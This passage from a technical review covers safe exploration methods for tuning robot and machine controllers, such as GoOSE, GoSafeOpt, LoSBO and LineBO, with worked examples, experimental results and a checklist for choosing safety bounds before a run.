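| Readings before the first safe path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Travel cost while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed about a fifth fewer readings than SEO, but its travel cost was 18 times as high. Suppose SMDP would take 1,000 readings and drive 100 kilometres. At these averages, GoOSE would take 300 readings and drive 12.7 kilometres, while SEO would take 384 readings and drive 0.7 kilometres. GoOSE would save 84 readings by driving 12 kilometres further, which is worthwhile only if avoiding one reading justifies driving about 140 metres, so a rover that measures the slope as it drives would hardly ever benefit.

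The main reason to use GoOSE on such a rover is therefore its guarantee that it will eventually find a safe path if one exists within the region that safe tests can reach. SEO may not find one. Turchetta and colleagues suggest lowering the priority of places far from the robot, which should reduce the driving without losing the guarantee, since their proof holds for any priorities. They did not test this change.

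### When the robot does not know how it will move

SageMPC and GoOSE assume that the robot ends up where it planned to go. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. The robot knows the limits it must respect, such as the edges of a track, but has to learn its own dynamics in one continuous run, with no chance to go back to the start after a mistake.

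The robot keeps a set of models consistent with its data. It follows a plan only if the plan is safe under every model and ends in the home set. To explore, it looks for a safe plan that leads to a state with highly uncertain dynamics under at least one model.

The true dynamics may take the robot off the predicted path, but it still learns something from the test. If it stays close to that path, it gets a reading near the uncertain state. If it strays far, it has passed through a state where its model was poor. The plan must aim for more uncertainty than a useful reading requires, to allow for the difference between the predicted and actual paths.

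This allowance can become very large. Suppose the model is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, and any difference between two paths grows by up to 20% per step. After 20 steps the paths could be 1.9 apart. If differences instead shrink by 10% per step, the paths stay within 0.09 of each other. The proof therefore suits systems with a stabilising controller much better than unstable ones.

The full algorithm, SageDynX, learns the dynamics only as far as the task requires. It compares the best result possible under any plausible model with the result it can already guarantee, and stops exploring when the two are close enough. Prajapat and colleagues prove that it stops after a limited number of tests, and that the final policy is close to the best over the planning horizon.

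They also derive a minimum number of samples that any method needs. For a Gaussian kernel, SageDynX's limit matches this minimum apart from logarithmic factors, but these can be large. With four state variables and a tolerance of 0.01, the factor is about 21 in the minimum and about 200,000 in SageDynX's limit, so the match is weak evidence of practical efficiency.

In simulations, a drone had to trace a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances, and a car had to follow a race track. Averaged over ten random seeds, the regret of SageDynX was about a tenth of that of two alternatives. One never updated its model, and the other explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before trying to follow the path. For the car, planning each control sequence took about 32 milliseconds.

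The two alternatives did not include a greedy robot, which would follow its best certified plan and learn from the data it collects along the way. It might do well on a race track, because following the track produces data about exactly the states that matter. The gain over the two-stage method also depends on how long the researchers made that method explore.

SageDynX guarantees safety throughout, but it guarantees performance only over the planning horizon. The robot also needs a good model of its dynamics in the home set from the start. The method requires a firm upper limit on the noise as well, and this limit can make the robot's plans overly cautious.

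### Moves with random outcomes

A rover on sand or ice may skid even if its operator knows exactly how likely it is to skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* extends GoOSE's approach to this case. Each action can lead to several states with known probabilities, and the search learns only which states are safe. A state enters the safe set if it meets three conditions:

- The state itself is safe.
- From there the robot can return to its initial safe set without entering an uncertified state, whatever the random outcomes.
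- The robot can get there from the current safe set without leaving the states that meet the first two conditions.

After each expansion, the method uses the readings to find states that meet the first condition, then removes those that fail the second or the third. The researchers developed it for discrete states before relaxing it for continuous ones. They also adapted it to robots that push unfamiliar objects, where the danger may be knocking something over. They tested it in simulation and demonstrated it on a robot arm.

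Random movement can make an otherwise safe route unsafe. For example, a rover on a grid might sometimes slip one square sideways as it moves along a straight corridor with hazards on both sides. If the corridor is one or two squares wide, any forward move could end in a hazard, so the rover cannot use it even if every square in it is certified safe. If the corridor is three squares wide, the rover can advance along the middle. A slip still leaves it on a safe square, and it can step back to the middle before moving forward again.

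## Safe regions that are not connected to the starting point

Deliberate expansion gets a search over a ridge in the loss but not across a strip of unsafe settings. SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE test only settings certified as safe, so when unsafe settings separate two safe regions, the search stays in the region where it started.

*BOATS* gives an example in which the safe settings run from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, with the lowest loss at 14. SafeOpt started in the first region and found the best setting there, but after 30 tests it had not reached the second region, and more tests would not have helped.

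Such gaps also occur in real applications. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) point out in *GoSafe* that they arise even in linear systems with adjustable controllers. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (2026) warns that the safe settings of a mobile network may also form separate regions.

### Why certificates stop at the gap

Take the example with two valleys again, with L = 1, a loss of 0 at setting 2 and a loss of −1 at setting 8. This time let q(x) = |x − 5| − 1, so that everything between 4 and 6 is unsafe. Setting 8 is exactly as safe as setting 2, since q is 2 at both. Each test certifies settings up to a distance of q(x)/L:

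| Setting tested | q | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3.9 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |

Testing closer to the gap doesn't help, because the safety margin shrinks as fast as the distance. The same happens with any constraint that respects L. If b is an unsafe setting, then q(b) is negative, so

q(x) ≤ q(b) + L·d(x, b) < L·d(x, b).

The radius q(x)/L is therefore always smaller than the distance from x to the unsafe setting b, so no ball can contain an unsafe setting or extend across a gap between safe regions. Even a narrow gap blocks the search completely, and knowing q exactly on the near side does not help.

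The usual measures of success don't reveal the problem. Setting 8 is outside the reachable safe set, so a search that recommends setting 2 has zero simple regret. Finding setting 8 requires either a test that isn't certified as safe or information from outside the search. Prajapat and colleagues accept this limit in their work on learning a robot's dynamics, because discovering a disconnected safe policy would mean running policies that might be unsafe.

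A Gaussian process can certify settings that no Lipschitz ball covers, so it might jump a narrow gap. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, work out a limit on how far it can jump. The limit exists because common kernels treat distant settings as almost unrelated. Suppose there are N readings with noise variance σ², and the kernel value between a new setting and each tested one is at most δ. For normalised data and a safety limit of zero, the model's probability that the new setting is safe is then at most

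Φ( (Nδ/σ²) / √(1 − Nδ²/σ²) ).

In their example, with ten readings, σ² = 0.01 and β = 2, no setting more than 0.56 from the data can qualify, and the two safe regions are more than 0.7 apart. This limit grows with the number of readings. For the same kernel, it reaches about 0.72 at 100 readings, so the theorem alone may no longer rule out a crossing. But the formula describes a worst case, and in their example the certified region hardly grew as the search added readings.

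### Interrupting a test before it does harm

The methods so far treat a test as a single event that is either safe or unsafe. But a test of a robot's controller lasts for some time, and the robot usually passes through safe states before anything goes wrong. GoSafe, the method of Baumann and colleagues, starts an uncertified controller, monitors the robot's state during the test, and switches to a known safe backup controller while the backup can still prevent a violation.

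Let x be the controller's setting and z the state of the system, such as its position and speed. The constraint becomes q(x, z), the smallest safety margin over the whole run if controller x takes over in state z. SafeOpt always starts from the same state and varies only x. GoSafe has three stages:

1. Run SafeOpt from the normal starting state.
2. Test certified pairs of controller and starting state, choosing the most uncertain expander each time. The result is a map of the states from which at least one known controller is safe.
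3. Start an uncertified controller from a state on the map. If the system reaches the edge of the map, switch to a backup that is certified there. If the run ends without a switch, add the controller to the safe set and go back to stage 1.

Without stage 2, the map would be small, and GoSafe would have to interrupt many harmless runs in stage 3. An interruption shows only that the system reached the edge of the known states, not that the controller is unsafe. GoSafe can therefore test an interrupted controller again if the map later grows past the point where the run stopped.

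This procedure requires a good deal from the system:

- The operator can measure the whole state during a run, and often enough that the system cannot move far between measurements.
- A switch takes effect almost immediately.
- A backup works from every state in which a switch may be necessary.
- Safety depends on the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance to a wall. With a limit on a total, such as the heat released during a run, the uncertified controller could use up most of the allowance before the backup took over.
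- For stage 2, the operator can start the system in states other than the usual one.

If the confidence bounds and Lipschitz constants are valid, then with probability at least 1 − δ no run, including interrupted ones, violates a constraint. Baumann and colleagues also prove that GoSafe comes within ε of the best safe controller overall, provided that this controller's run never touches the edge of the largest map that GoSafe can learn safely. If the best controller takes the robot through states with no known backup, GoSafe will interrupt it every time. The theorem does not limit the number of tests.

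Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a rotating arm that has to keep it upright. They tuned two gains and measured the state 50 times a second. Stage 1 took 20 tests and stage 2 took 100. Most runs in stage 3 ended early, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. Finding that controller took more than 100 extra tests. The pole did not fall in any of the runs.

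For comparison, an optimiser that discourages failures but allows them found a similar controller after 28 tests with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 tests with 7 failures in another. It was fast partly because its model assumed smoother functions than GoSafe's did.

### GoSafeOpt collects backups along the way

Stage 2 becomes impractical when the state has many variables. A grid with 20 values for each of six variables has 64 million states, and GoSafe would need to consider each of them with every controller. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) describes more than three state variables as already difficult for GoSafe, and its method drops this stage.

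Instead, GoSafeOpt stores every state it measures during a safe run, along with the controller used. If the system passed safely through state z under controller x, then x will also be safe when it takes over in z, because what happens next depends only on the current state and the controller. A single run therefore provides a backup controller for many states without extra tests. The safety margin from z onwards is also at least as large as the margin for the whole run, so the lower bound l(x) from the normal start applies at z too.

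During an uncertified run, GoSafeOpt repeatedly checks whether some stored pair (x_s, z_s) satisfies

l(x_s) ≥ L_z·(d(z, z_s) + Ξ).

Here z is the current state, L_z limits how fast the margin changes with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two checks. If no pair qualifies, GoSafeOpt switches to the backup with the largest guaranteed margin. The switch still happens in time because some backup had a margin of at least L_z·Ξ at the previous check, and the state has moved by at most Ξ since then, so that backup's margin cannot have fallen below zero.

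The rule shows why measurements have to be frequent. If l(x_s) is 0.5, L_z is 2 and Ξ is 0.05, the system may stray up to 0.20 from a stored state. With checks a fifth as often, Ξ could be 0.25, and the system could not stray at all. Any delay in switching similarly reduces the allowed distance.

Between these global tests, GoSafeOpt runs SafeOpt in each region it has found. For the next global test, it picks the most uncertain controller outside the safe set, excluding any whose test it has already interrupted. In theory it finishes exploring a region before looking for another, but in practice it switches between local and global search after a fixed number of tests. In a small simulation of 20 tests with two safe regions, five local tests before each global search worked better than ten. With only one, the search got stuck, presumably because it had stored too few backups.

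Sukhija and colleagues prove that GoSafeOpt comes within ε of the best safe controller if two conditions hold. Some controller in the same region as the best one must complete its run within the states that the backups cover, and ordinary safe exploration must lead from that controller to the best one. They expect these conditions to hold often, because good controllers tend to visit similar states. The conditions are less likely to hold when the better region involves a completely different way of moving. GoSafe might then have an advantage, because it deliberately explores new states.

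### Results on the Franka arm

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, in two simulated tasks and one real one. They compared it with SafeOpt in the first task and, in the other two, with SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt for problems with more parameters.

| | Simulated reaching | Simulated path following | Real path following |
|---|---|---|---|
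| Controller parameters | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| State variables | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Runs of each method | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Tests per run | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Safe tests, GoSafeOpt | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Safe tests, SafeOpt or SafeOptSwarm | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The reaching task is the clearest evidence that GoSafeOpt can cross gaps between safe regions, because a grid search in the simulator had already found a separate safe region. SafeOpt never reached that region and barely improved on its seed. GoSafeOpt reached it and found a controller within 0.007 of the grid search's best result. About four of its 4,000 tests were unsafe. These occurred during local exploration with certified settings, not during the uncertified runs, so the confidence bounds caused them rather than the backups.

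In the real task, the arm had to follow a path without hitting a wall. The three parameters were multipliers between 0 and 1.2 for the controller's gains, where 1 is the manufacturer's setting. Each run started with all three at 0.6. The arm's state was available 250 times a second, and GoSafeOpt checked 100 times a second whether to switch to a backup controller. At that rate, a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 1 centimetre between checks. When an uncertified controller drove the arm towards the wall, the backup took over and moved it away.

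GoSafeOpt found considerably better controllers than SafeOptSwarm. It recommended 1.2 for two of the multipliers, and the resulting controller followed the path more accurately than the manufacturer's. Both values are at the upper limit of the search range, so even higher gains might have been better.

This doesn't prove that GoSafeOpt crossed a gap on the real arm, because Sukhija and colleagues say they cannot show that the task has separate safe regions. GoSafeOpt may instead have jumped ahead within a single region that SafeOptSwarm would have explored given more than 50 tests. That would still be useful when tests are expensive, but three runs per method are too few to estimate the benefit precisely.

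### Recent work on backups

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to improve the backup, mostly for systems whose dynamics the operator can model. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such methods. It defines a backup policy as one that keeps the system inside a small base set and can return it there from surrounding states within a fixed time, without leaving the safe set. One method treats all these surrounding states as safe. The other two check a planned path that ends with the backup, and switch to the backup when necessary. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) computes the backup path before it considers paths that explore.

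The operator has to interrupt fewer runs when the backup covers more states. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains a policy to steer the system back to the base set from as many states as possible. The base set and its controller need a proof of safety, but the trained policy doesn't, because a state counts as safe only if the predicted run from it returns to the base set in time. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) enlarges the set of covered states while the system is running.

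These methods rely on predicted runs, whereas GoSafeOpt needs only measured ones. They are also mainly for recovering safely, not for finding a second region of good controllers. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, is more similar to GoSafeOpt. It applies interruption to reinforcement learning by treating a switch to the backup policy as the end of the run.

### Other ways across

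The simplest remedy is to start with a seed in each region. In the two-valley example, a second seed at setting 8 has a margin of 2 and immediately certifies everything from 6 to 10. A few known safe settings near 14 would also have been enough in the *BOATS* example. But somebody must already know that these settings are safe, so extra seeds cannot lead to a region nobody suspects.

A simulator can find safe regions that are disconnected from the starting point, because unsafe runs in it cause no damage. The safety of the first real test in such a region depends on the simulator being accurate there, which readings from the starting region can't confirm. An operator who trusts the simulator completely can use a point it finds as a seed. Otherwise, the operator can add the simulated results to the data and give them less weight than real readings.

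Li and colleagues look for disconnected safe regions with a Gaussian process that models two tasks together, one with plenty of data and one with little. The task with plenty of data can be a simulation or an earlier machine of the same type. In their example, the additional data made it possible to certify a second safe region that the single-task model had missed.

How much this can certify depends on the correlation between the tasks. Suppose both constraints have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the first task's value at some setting is known to be 1. If the correlation is ρ and there are no real readings nearby, the lower bound for the second task is

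ρ − 2·√(1 − ρ²), with β = 2.

This is 0.03 for a correlation ρ of 0.9, barely enough to certify the setting as safe, but −0.20 for a correlation of 0.85, which is too low. A small error in ρ can therefore make the first test beyond the gap unsafe. The real readings used to estimate ρ all come from the near side of the gap, where the two tasks may be more alike than elsewhere.

The last option is to accept some failures. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, let the operator limit both the number of failures and the number of tests. Their method explores the safe regions it has found and risks tests outside them when little further improvement seems likely inside. It doesn't need a safe seed. If one risky test in five fails, a limit of three failures allows about 15 such tests on average. Marco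 and colleagues intend the method for cases such as industrial drilling, where a bad setting breaks a drill bit, and not for systems that could injure people.

### When a test cannot be interrupted

GoSafe and GoSafeOpt are of no use for a drug that a patient has already swallowed, because monitoring may reveal harm but no backup can remove the drug. An infusion is only partly better, because the drug already in the blood keeps acting after the pump stops. Even an electrical stimulator, which the operator can switch off at once, may have started a seizure that continues without the current. In each case, safety depends on whether switching to the backup still works from the state the patient has reached.

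Such trials could technically accept failures, but each failure harms a patient. The remaining options are extra seeds, simulations and data from other patients, which all depend on knowledge from outside the trial. If none of these is reliable enough, the operator has to settle for the best setting in the safe region that contains the seed.

If a single drug's toxicity only rises with the dose, the safe doses form one continuous range, with no unsafe gap to cross. The difficulty arises with choices that have no such order, such as which electrodes of a stimulator to activate.

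## Setting the safety bounds, and searching over many parameters

Every method described so far, greedy or not, can stall if its safety bounds are too wide and can test something harmful if they are too narrow. The operator has to set their width before the first test, usually by choosing β.

### How β decides where a search stalls

Suppose the model uses a Gaussian kernel, so that two settings a distance d apart have the kernel value k = exp(−d²/2), and its prior guess is zero. One noise-free test has returned q = 1. At distance d from that test, the best guess for q is k and the uncertainty is √(1 − k²). The lower bound is at least zero when k ≥ β·√(1 − k²), which means

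d ≤ √ln(1 + 1/β²).

This half-width of the certified region is 0.47 for β = 2, 0.32 for β = 3 and 0.10 for β = 10.

Now suppose the seed is at 0, the settings are 0.2 apart and q is 1 everywhere. The operator knows the loss, which is higher at 0.2 than at the seed but lower at 0.4.

| β | Settings certified after testing the seed | Greedy rule | Rule that tests expanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Moves to 0.4 | Can test 0.4 at once |
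| 3 | 0.2 | Stays at the seed | Tests 0.2, which certifies 0.4 |
| 10 | None | Stays at the seed | Stays at the seed |

With β = 3, the operator can end the stall by changing the sampling rule. With β = 10, changing the rule doesn't help, but a finer grid would, because a setting at 0.05 would qualify. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) also notes that a denser grid improves exploration in safe optimisation.

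The first certified region has half-width ℓ·√ln(1 + q²/β²), where q is the reading at the seed in units of the prior standard deviation and ℓ is the kernel's length scale. Doubling the seed's safety margin therefore enlarges this region as much as halving β, without making the bounds less reliable. Doubling ℓ doubles the half-width, but the operator can justify this only if q varies that slowly.

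### The β that theory requires

Fiedler and colleagues give the formula that most analyses of SafeOpt use to keep the bounds valid throughout a run with probability at least 1 − δ:

β = M + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here R limits the size of the noise, and γ is the most information the tests so far could have given, as in SafeOpt's bound. M is an upper limit on the norm of q, which measures how large and irregular q is relative to the kernel. With M = 10, R = 0.1, γ = 20 and δ = 0.01, β is 10.7, and even without noise it could not fall below 10.

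The fixed values that experimenters choose are much smaller. Fiedler and colleagues list papers that set β to 2, 3 or 4, and the GoOSE simulations used 3. If q came from the assumed Gaussian process, the lower bound at any one setting would have a 0.13% chance of being too high with β = 3. But if a search relied on 100 independent bounds, the chance that at least one was too high would be about 13%, and with β = 2 it would be 90%. Using a fixed β therefore removes both the safety guarantee and SafeOpt's guarantee against stalling, because the proof that SafeOpt won't stall assumes valid bounds.

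To restore the guarantee, an operator needs M, which is rarely known. The norm depends on the whole function, including parts far from the seed. With the Gaussian kernel above, one kernel-shaped bump of height 1 has a norm of 1, and 100 such bumps far apart have a norm of 10. An operator can't tell from readings near one bump how many others there are. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a numerical limit on the norm from realistic prior knowledge, except in trivial cases.

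### What happens when the norm is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect using 100 random functions of one parameter, all with a norm of 10. In a preliminary check, they generated 10,000 data sets for each function and computed bounds with β = 2. On average, the true function fell outside the bounds at one or more points in 27% of the data sets, but this percentage varied widely between functions.

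A bound that fails somewhere does not always lead to an unsafe test, so they also ran the search 10,000 times per function. They compared three methods: SafeOpt using β = 2, SafeOpt using β calculated from an assumed norm, and their own method, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), which doesn't use the norm.

| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with an unsafe test | The same, for the worst function | Final performance |
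|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO, β = 2 | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The averages for unsafe runs understate the danger, because an operator has only one function to optimise and it may be like the worst one. The first column matters most for stalling. Although SafeOpt deliberately tests expanders, almost a third of its runs stalled at the start with the correct norm, and doubling the norm to be careful raises that to two in three.

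The kernel can be wrong too. When Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt a length scale four times too long, but the correct norm for the true kernel, roughly a tenth of the runs were unsafe. (The paper gives 12.57% for all runs but 9.43% for the worst function, and the overall rate cannot be higher than the worst function's.) Stenger and colleagues cite a safe-optimisation experiment in autonomous racing that broke its limits because the model settings were badly chosen.

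In safe optimisation, any trial runs used to choose β would themselves have to be safe, so the operator can't simply try several values and keep the one that works, as in ordinary optimisation.

### LoSBO relies on a Lipschitz constant instead

LoSBO chooses its tests as SafeOpt does, but certifies settings only by the Lipschitz rule with a noise limit E. A reading y at x certifies the setting x′ if y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0. If L and E are correct, LoSBO never makes an unsafe test, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee allows a small probability of one. The Gaussian process only guides the search, so a poor kernel can waste tests but not make them unsafe, and the operator may change β during the run.

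The Lipschitz assumption is also weaker. With a Gaussian kernel, a function whose norm is at most M can change by at most M/ℓ per unit of distance, so M and the correct kernel give a value for L, while L alone doesn't determine either of them. L is also easier for an engineer to justify than M.

The drawback is that LoSBO's exploration is weaker in theory, because it certifies from single readings and never averages them. Suppose q(x) is 0.3, readings err by up to 0.1, and L is 2. A cautious operator sets E to twice the true limit, as Fiedler and colleagues did, which makes it 0.2. The highest possible reading is then 0.4, which certifies a radius of (0.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.1. Exact knowledge of q(x) would certify 0.15, but repeated tests cannot close that gap, and a setting with q below 0.1 never certifies any neighbour.

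SafeOpt's proof against stalling fails for the same reason, since the model can become certain about q at an expander without the certified region growing. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some cases, though none appeared in their experiments. Those experiments gave LoSBO a valid L, calculated from the test functions. The table therefore shows the effect of a wrong norm but not of a wrong L, which could make LoSBO unsafe too.

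### Newer ways to set the bounds

Some researchers still hope to find the norm. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) is about estimating it from samples. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* argues that earlier estimates of this kind are either heuristic or valid only for a typical function from an assumed population, so they lack the worst-case guarantee that the norm was supposed to provide.

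Other work concentrates on the noise. The usual formula for β assumes that large errors are very rare, which can be false for radar readings or network delays. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, only require that the operator can simulate the noise. Before each test, their method draws many simulated errors and takes the largest as its noise limit. For a single function, the number of draws m must satisfy

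(1 − ν)^m ≤ 6κ/(π²t²),

where t is the number of the test, ν is the accepted chance that a real error exceeds the limit, and κ is the accepted chance that the draws were unrepresentative at some point in the run. With ν and κ both at 1%, this takes 508 draws for the first test and 1,287 for the fiftieth, which costs only computing time. The method then adds a term for these noise limits to the norm of q, so it still needs the norm, and β is still at least that large.

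*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, from April 2026, doesn't need a norm or a Lipschitz constant. The operator describes how to generate random functions that resemble q, including functions with sudden jumps. The method generates many of these functions, adjusts each one to match the readings minus simulated noise, and uses their lowest and highest values at each setting as the bounds.

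The required number of functions grows with the size of the grid. For 100 settings, one loss and one constraint, a 10% chance that the bounds fail and 99% confidence in that figure, the basic formula requires about 4,500 functions. A grid with ten values for each of six parameters would need about 40 million. The method also replaces the unknown norm with an assumption about a whole population of functions, so the guarantee holds only if q really resembles the generated functions. On a real Furuta pendulum, the method improved the controller considerably in 20 tests, none of which was unsafe.

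The remaining approach adjusts β during the run. It comes from *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), and Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, extend it to trials in which a new treatment must not do much worse than the standard one. The operator sets an acceptable rate of unsafe tests, and the method keeps a score e, which rises after an unsafe test and falls after a safe one. The width follows from

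β = Φ⁻¹((1 + e)/2), with e kept between 0 and 1,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose the operator accepts 10% unsafe tests in a run of 100, e starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.5. Then β starts at 0.67. One unsafe test raises e to 0.96 and β to 2.05, and after about 11 safe tests β is back near its starting value.

When a search stalls by repeatedly returning to a safe setting, it makes no unsafe tests, so β keeps falling and the certified region grows until the search can move on. At e = 0, β is zero and the search accepts any setting whose best guess is safe. The method needs no norm, but the operator must accept some harmful tests, up to ten in this example. Avery and colleagues suggest a rate of 1% for a blood-pressure trial, and they treat the standard treatment as a safe choice that the trial can always return to.

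### Why many parameters push users towards greedy or local rules

Stenger and colleagues found that the vast majority of hardware experiments tuned fewer than ten parameters, whereas simulation studies of ordinary Bayesian optimisation often tune more than 100. Only 16 of the 110 papers they reviewed used safe exploration. Part of the difficulty in searching safely over many parameters is that SafeOpt needs a grid to find its expanders.

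Mapping the full safe region would take far too many tests, even with unlimited computing power, so the practical aim is to find a good setting that can be reached from the seed.

Stenger and colleagues describe trust-region methods, which are local methods that search a small area around the best setting found so far. They enlarge the area after an improvement and shrink it after a failure. Keeping changes small makes the search less likely to try an unstable controller but doesn't guarantee safety, and the result depends on the starting point.

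The alternative is to assume more structure. SafeCtrlBO, the method in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, models the loss and constraints as sums of terms that each depend on one or a few parameters. A test then gives information about distant settings that share some of its parameter values. SafeCtrlBO first tests settings on the boundary of the certified region, then switches to SAFE-UCB's rule. It tuned several controllers of a real electric motor together. The theoretical limit on the number of tests in the first stage still grows as (β√d/ε)^d for d parameters. With six parameters, β = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is about 14 billion tests before multiplying by any constant, so we can learn little from the proof about whether a real run will miss a good region.

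### LineBO searches one line at a time

LineBO, from *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, replaces one search over many parameters with a series of one-dimensional searches. It draws a line through the best setting found so far, optimises along that line, moves to the best setting on it and draws another line. The direction can be random, along a single parameter or along an estimate of the steepest descent. The safe version runs SafeOpt on each line, where a grid of 50 points is enough, whereas a grid over the full space would need every combination of 50 values per parameter. All the lines share one Gaussian process, so readings from earlier lines remain useful.

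Searching along random lines without safety constraints can be slow far from the optimum. Reducing the error tenfold there can take 10^((m − 1)/2) times as many lines, where m is the number of directions in which the loss really varies. This factor is 100 for m = 5 and 100,000 for m = 11. The search is much faster close to a bowl-shaped minimum. With ten parameters and a bowl twice as steep in its steepest direction as in its flattest, each line removes at least 5% of the remaining error on average, so 45 lines reduce it tenfold, until the error reaches the accuracy of the line searches.

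With safety constraints, LineBO can miss settings that SafeOpt would reach. The paper's example is a U-shaped safe region. Suppose the seed is at the tip of one arm, the best setting is at the tip of the other, and the loss rises towards the bend. A straight line between the tips passes through unsafe settings. Running SafeOpt on a line down the first arm certifies settings near the bend as safe, but their loss is higher than the seed's, so LineBO draws its next line through the seed again. LineBO explores each line properly, but it gets stuck in the same way as the robot behind the wall because it chooses the lines greedily. If the safe region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two safe settings is safe, LineBO doesn't have this problem.

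In simulations with two, six and ten parameters, the safe versions of LineBO clearly outperformed a grid-free variant of SafeOpt. They also clearly outperformed SafeOpt itself, which ran only on the two-parameter problem. The starting point strongly affected the results, as we'd expect from a local method.

The researchers also used LineBO on the Swiss Free Electron Laser, an accelerator that produces short X-ray pulses. The safe version kept the pulse energy above a set minimum. This minimum protected the laser's users more than the machine, because monitors for electron losses were not available at the time. After 600 tests, which took about 15 minutes, the safe version had found a setting that gave a higher pulse energy than the experts' earlier one. A single run with 40 parameters also succeeded.

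The laser suited LineBO because each measurement took less than a second. The SafeCtrlBO paper objects that LineBO often needs hundreds of tests, sometimes over a thousand, while a test of a motor controller can take several minutes and wears the hardware. At five minutes per test, 600 tests would take 50 hours.

### LoS-GP-UCB keeps every direction but drops the expanders

Fiedler and colleagues' greedy method, LoS-GP-UCB, combines LoSBO's certificates with SAFE-UCB's rule. It therefore needs no grid and, unlike LineBO, can move in any direction at every test. In a U-shaped region, it could in principle get around the bend, but only if the uncertainty bonus makes the high-loss settings there worth testing.

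With LoS-GP-UCB, unlike plain SAFE-UCB, the operator can raise β to increase the bonus without widening the safety bounds. In the two-valley example with an unknown loss and exact readings, SAFE-UCB with β = 2 needed an uncertainty of 4 about the loss to continue from setting 5 to setting 6. With β = 8, LoS-GP-UCB would need an uncertainty of only 1. So if the certified region stops growing, the operator can raise β and continue safely, but only when the loss is unknown.

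There is little evidence on searches over many parameters. For their comparisons with random search, Fiedler and colleagues found L by evaluating each function on a fine grid, which no operator of a real system could do. Nobody seems to have compared LoS-GP-UCB with LineBO under the same safety assumptions, so the choice between them depends on whether the operator trusts a value of L and how many tests the budget allows.

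### Settings to check before a run

1. **The first step.** Work out whether a typical reading at the seed would certify at least one other setting. For a Gaussian kernel, compare ℓ·√ln(1 + q²/β²) with the grid spacing, allowing for noise. If the region is too small, try a finer grid or a seed with a larger margin before lowering β.

2. **The prior guess for q.** Stenger and colleagues recommend scaling readings to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which is sensible in ordinary optimisation but can be dangerous here. Suppose the first readings of q average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. After scaling, the safety limit is at −5, but the lower bound far from the data is only −β. With β = 3, the model would certify every setting on offer. The lower bound must be below the limit wherever there are no data.

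3. **The length scale and the noise.** Fix these before the run, as many of the safe experiments that Stenger and colleagues reviewed did. If the program re-estimates them from a few readings in a flat area, it may choose a long length scale and certify distant settings. When in doubt, choose a shorter one and accept slower expansion.

4. **The source of β, or of L and E.** For a guaranteed β, write down the assumed norm and the reason for it. If β is simply 2 or 3, treat the search as cautious rather than guaranteed safe. For a Lipschitz method, take L and E from physics, a simulator or the sensor's specification. Estimating L from the run's own readings is circular, because those tests already had to be safe.

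5. **A rehearsal.** Run the complete search many times in a simulator, with varied seeds and noise, and count both the unsafe runs and the runs that never left the seed. If 300 independent runs contain no unsafe test, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, but only for systems that behave like the simulator.

6. **The number of parameters.** Divide the budget by the tests needed for one line. If a line takes 15 tests and the budget is 60, LineBO can search only four lines, too few to learn much about ten parameters. Fixing the less important parameters at their seed values would then be a better use of the budget.
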